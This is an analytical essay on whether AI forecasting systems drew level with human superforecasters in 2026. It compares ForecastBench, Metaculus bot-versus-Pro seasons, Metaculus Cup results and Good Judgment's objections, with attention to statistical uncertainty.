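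The Forecasting Research Institute announced the July result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The company Cassi had the leading system, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the benchmark, reported that superforecasters were still first overall on 6 July.

The forecast was therefore about right, and perhaps a few months late. But the Institute's announcement meant only that the test found no statistically significant difference between the two sides. For Google DeepMind's system, the p-value was 0.14, so equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Noisier data make parity in this sense easier to reach, and the human data are very noisy. By August only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Dominus calculated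 that their forecasts beat the market price by 0.017 on those questions, with a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.035. That margin of error equals about a year of progress by the models.

AI systems went quickly from the level of ordinary people to that of experts. In autumn 2024 the median member of the public ranked above every model on ForecastBench. Less than two years later, the best systems were level with superforecasters. By comparison, chess machines took 18 years to get from grandmaster level to the top.

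### What the date assumes about people

The trend line compares improving machines with a fixed human score, so it sets h, the human rate of improvement in the two-rate model, to zero. If superforecasters had improved by 0.004 a year, closing the October 2025 gap would have taken 1.7 years instead of 1.25. At 0.008 a year, it would have taken 2.5 years.

Human forecasters may well have improved, because they use AI too. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If superforecasters' Brier scores fell by 24%, from 0.081 to 0.062, the models would take another 1.2 years to catch up. Superforecasters would probably improve less than that, since skilled forecasters have less to gain from help than ordinary ones. The improvement would also happen only once unless the assistants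 kept getting better.

ForecastBench cannot show how much of this happened, because the Institute has not yet reported superforecaster results from after 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Forecasters who relied on judgement expected a longer wait. In February 2026 the Institute published a survey about when AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Within five months AI systems had drawn level with the superforecasters, at least statistically, though beating them is harder. Metaculus users were similarly cautious. In late 2025, a list of forecasts beside Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) gave January 2032 as the date when an AI program would be better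 than people at Metaculus forecasts.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus tests people and machines on the same questions at the same time, so its results already reflect any improvement in human forecasting. Each season, ten of its best forecasters, known as Pros, answer about 100 questions that AI forecasting systems, or bots, also answer. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the best bots, which it now chooses by their results on other questions. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

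The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots 65%, the bots score −21. If the bots gave it 79%, they score −1.3. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
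| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −7 to +6 |

The range for summer 2026 is a rough calculation from the published p-value.

A line through the first four seasons shows the bots falling further behind, by about 3.5 points a quarter. Anyone who applied the two-rate model in mid-2025 would therefore have forecast no crossing, but less than a year later the gap had almost closed. Sonas made the same kind of mistake with chess in 2003.

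Part of the early decline came from a change in the types of question. Wilson and Bash report that the first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions and that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice ones in early 2025. The bots did badly on these, scoring −23 and −33 in the second quarter of that year. In spring 2026 they scored −5 on multiple-choice questions and were slightly ahead on numeric ones, though there were few questions of either kind. They also improved from −15 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, so the change in question types does not explain the whole recovery.

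The spring result also depends on the measure used. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. Ranked individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, though Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the team result.

Metaculus (2026) also published parity dates, based on plain models that all use the same prompt. In February 2026 it projected that these models could pass the platform's community of forecasters by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In May the best models were still approaching the community's accuracy, so the first date was slightly too early. Metaculus then gave June 2027 as the parity date for the Pros.

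In autumn 2025 the top five purpose-built bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than plain versions of the same models. Plain models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that the bots' extra machinery was worth around nine months of progress. Nine months before June 2027 is September 2026, when the summer season ended with the two teams practically level. The close match is partly luck, since the summer margin of error is equivalent to about seven months of progress in either direction.

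The two kinds of machine differ much as Deep Blue and desktop computers did in chess. The parity date moves by most of a year depending on which kind is used for the comparison, and the plain models are the ones that most people can use.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. In the spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second, and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described the two sides as statistically tied. During the summer Cup, he reported that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning it at 15% and the chance of a bot winning any Cup before 2030 at 95%.

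A bot won the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* dates the win to 5 September and reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The 15% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.72, but it may still have been reasonable, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

Each Cup has only about fifty questions. In Metaculus's spring comparison of bots and Pros, the best individual Pro averaged 25.3 points over 99 questions, with a 95% range of 18.9 to 31.7. Over fifty questions the margin would be about 9 points either way, yet fewer than 5 points separated the first Pro from the ninth. A tournament of that length can separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but it cannot rank the strong ones. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the top ten people from spring were in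 the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

The number of AI entrants also affects how often an AI wins. Suppose ten contenders are equally skilled and five of them are AI systems. An AI then wins half of the tournaments, and AIs take the first two places 22% of the time. If only two of the ten were AI systems, an AI would win 20% of the time. A company can therefore bring the first AI victory forward by entering more bots, even if none of them is better. The win in September is consistent with a contest that had become level, and is weak evidence that the machines were ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

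Profits on prediction markets are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. But an AI system can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, so its profit depends on speed as well as accuracy.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. Both Good Judgment and the start-ups on the other side have a commercial interest in the answer.

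Its main objection is that the human benchmark is old. ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with superforecasters who worked largely alone in July 2024, with little chance to update their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently do better than individuals. The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, which is a good reason to doubt that ForecastBench alone can date the crossing.

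Much of this objection does not apply to Metaculus's results, because the Pros make new forecasts every season, have three days for each question, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July Good Judgment supported its case by citing the Pros' large lead over the bots in the results published by then, but in September Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the lead had become small in spring.

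Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The benchmark counts whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo as a market question, though anyone can settle it from a sports database. Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data, where the company expects people to do better. Some models also copy the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

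Dominus tested how well a forecaster could score by copying the displayed price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, copying would score 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, so simple copying cannot explain either result. The Institute's own plain models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, so the criticism fits them much better than it fits the leading system. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after he corrected for the number of tests, no entry, including the superforecasters', clearly beat it.

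As further evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. But for an event that happens, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight decisions a year. The test is too small to show much about forecasting in general.

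The objection about short horizons is harder to answer. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months, and the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are also mostly short-term. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* listed among the open problems long-range forecasts and conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that parity on questions about the next few months carries over to long-range or conditional questions.

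### The position in December 2026

The latest comparison, from 1 December 2026, is Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros beat the bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, so the sample gives no real indication of which team is better. The four best individuals were all Pros, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The best human therefore still seems to be ahead of the best bot, while neither team is clearly ahead.

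It is also unclear whether the bots will pull far ahead of people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose argument Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable, because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. If they are right, forecasting has a low ceiling, as draughts does.

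Results from the last two seasons are too uncertain to settle this. The bots gained 1 point on the Pros between spring and summer, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. At the plain models' pace of 0.9 points a month, they would have gained between 3 and 4 points in those four months, which is within that margin. If that pace continues, the bots will be about 11 points ahead a year after drawing level, roughly the lead the Pros had in 2024. A season of 100 questions would probably be enough to detect a lead of that size.
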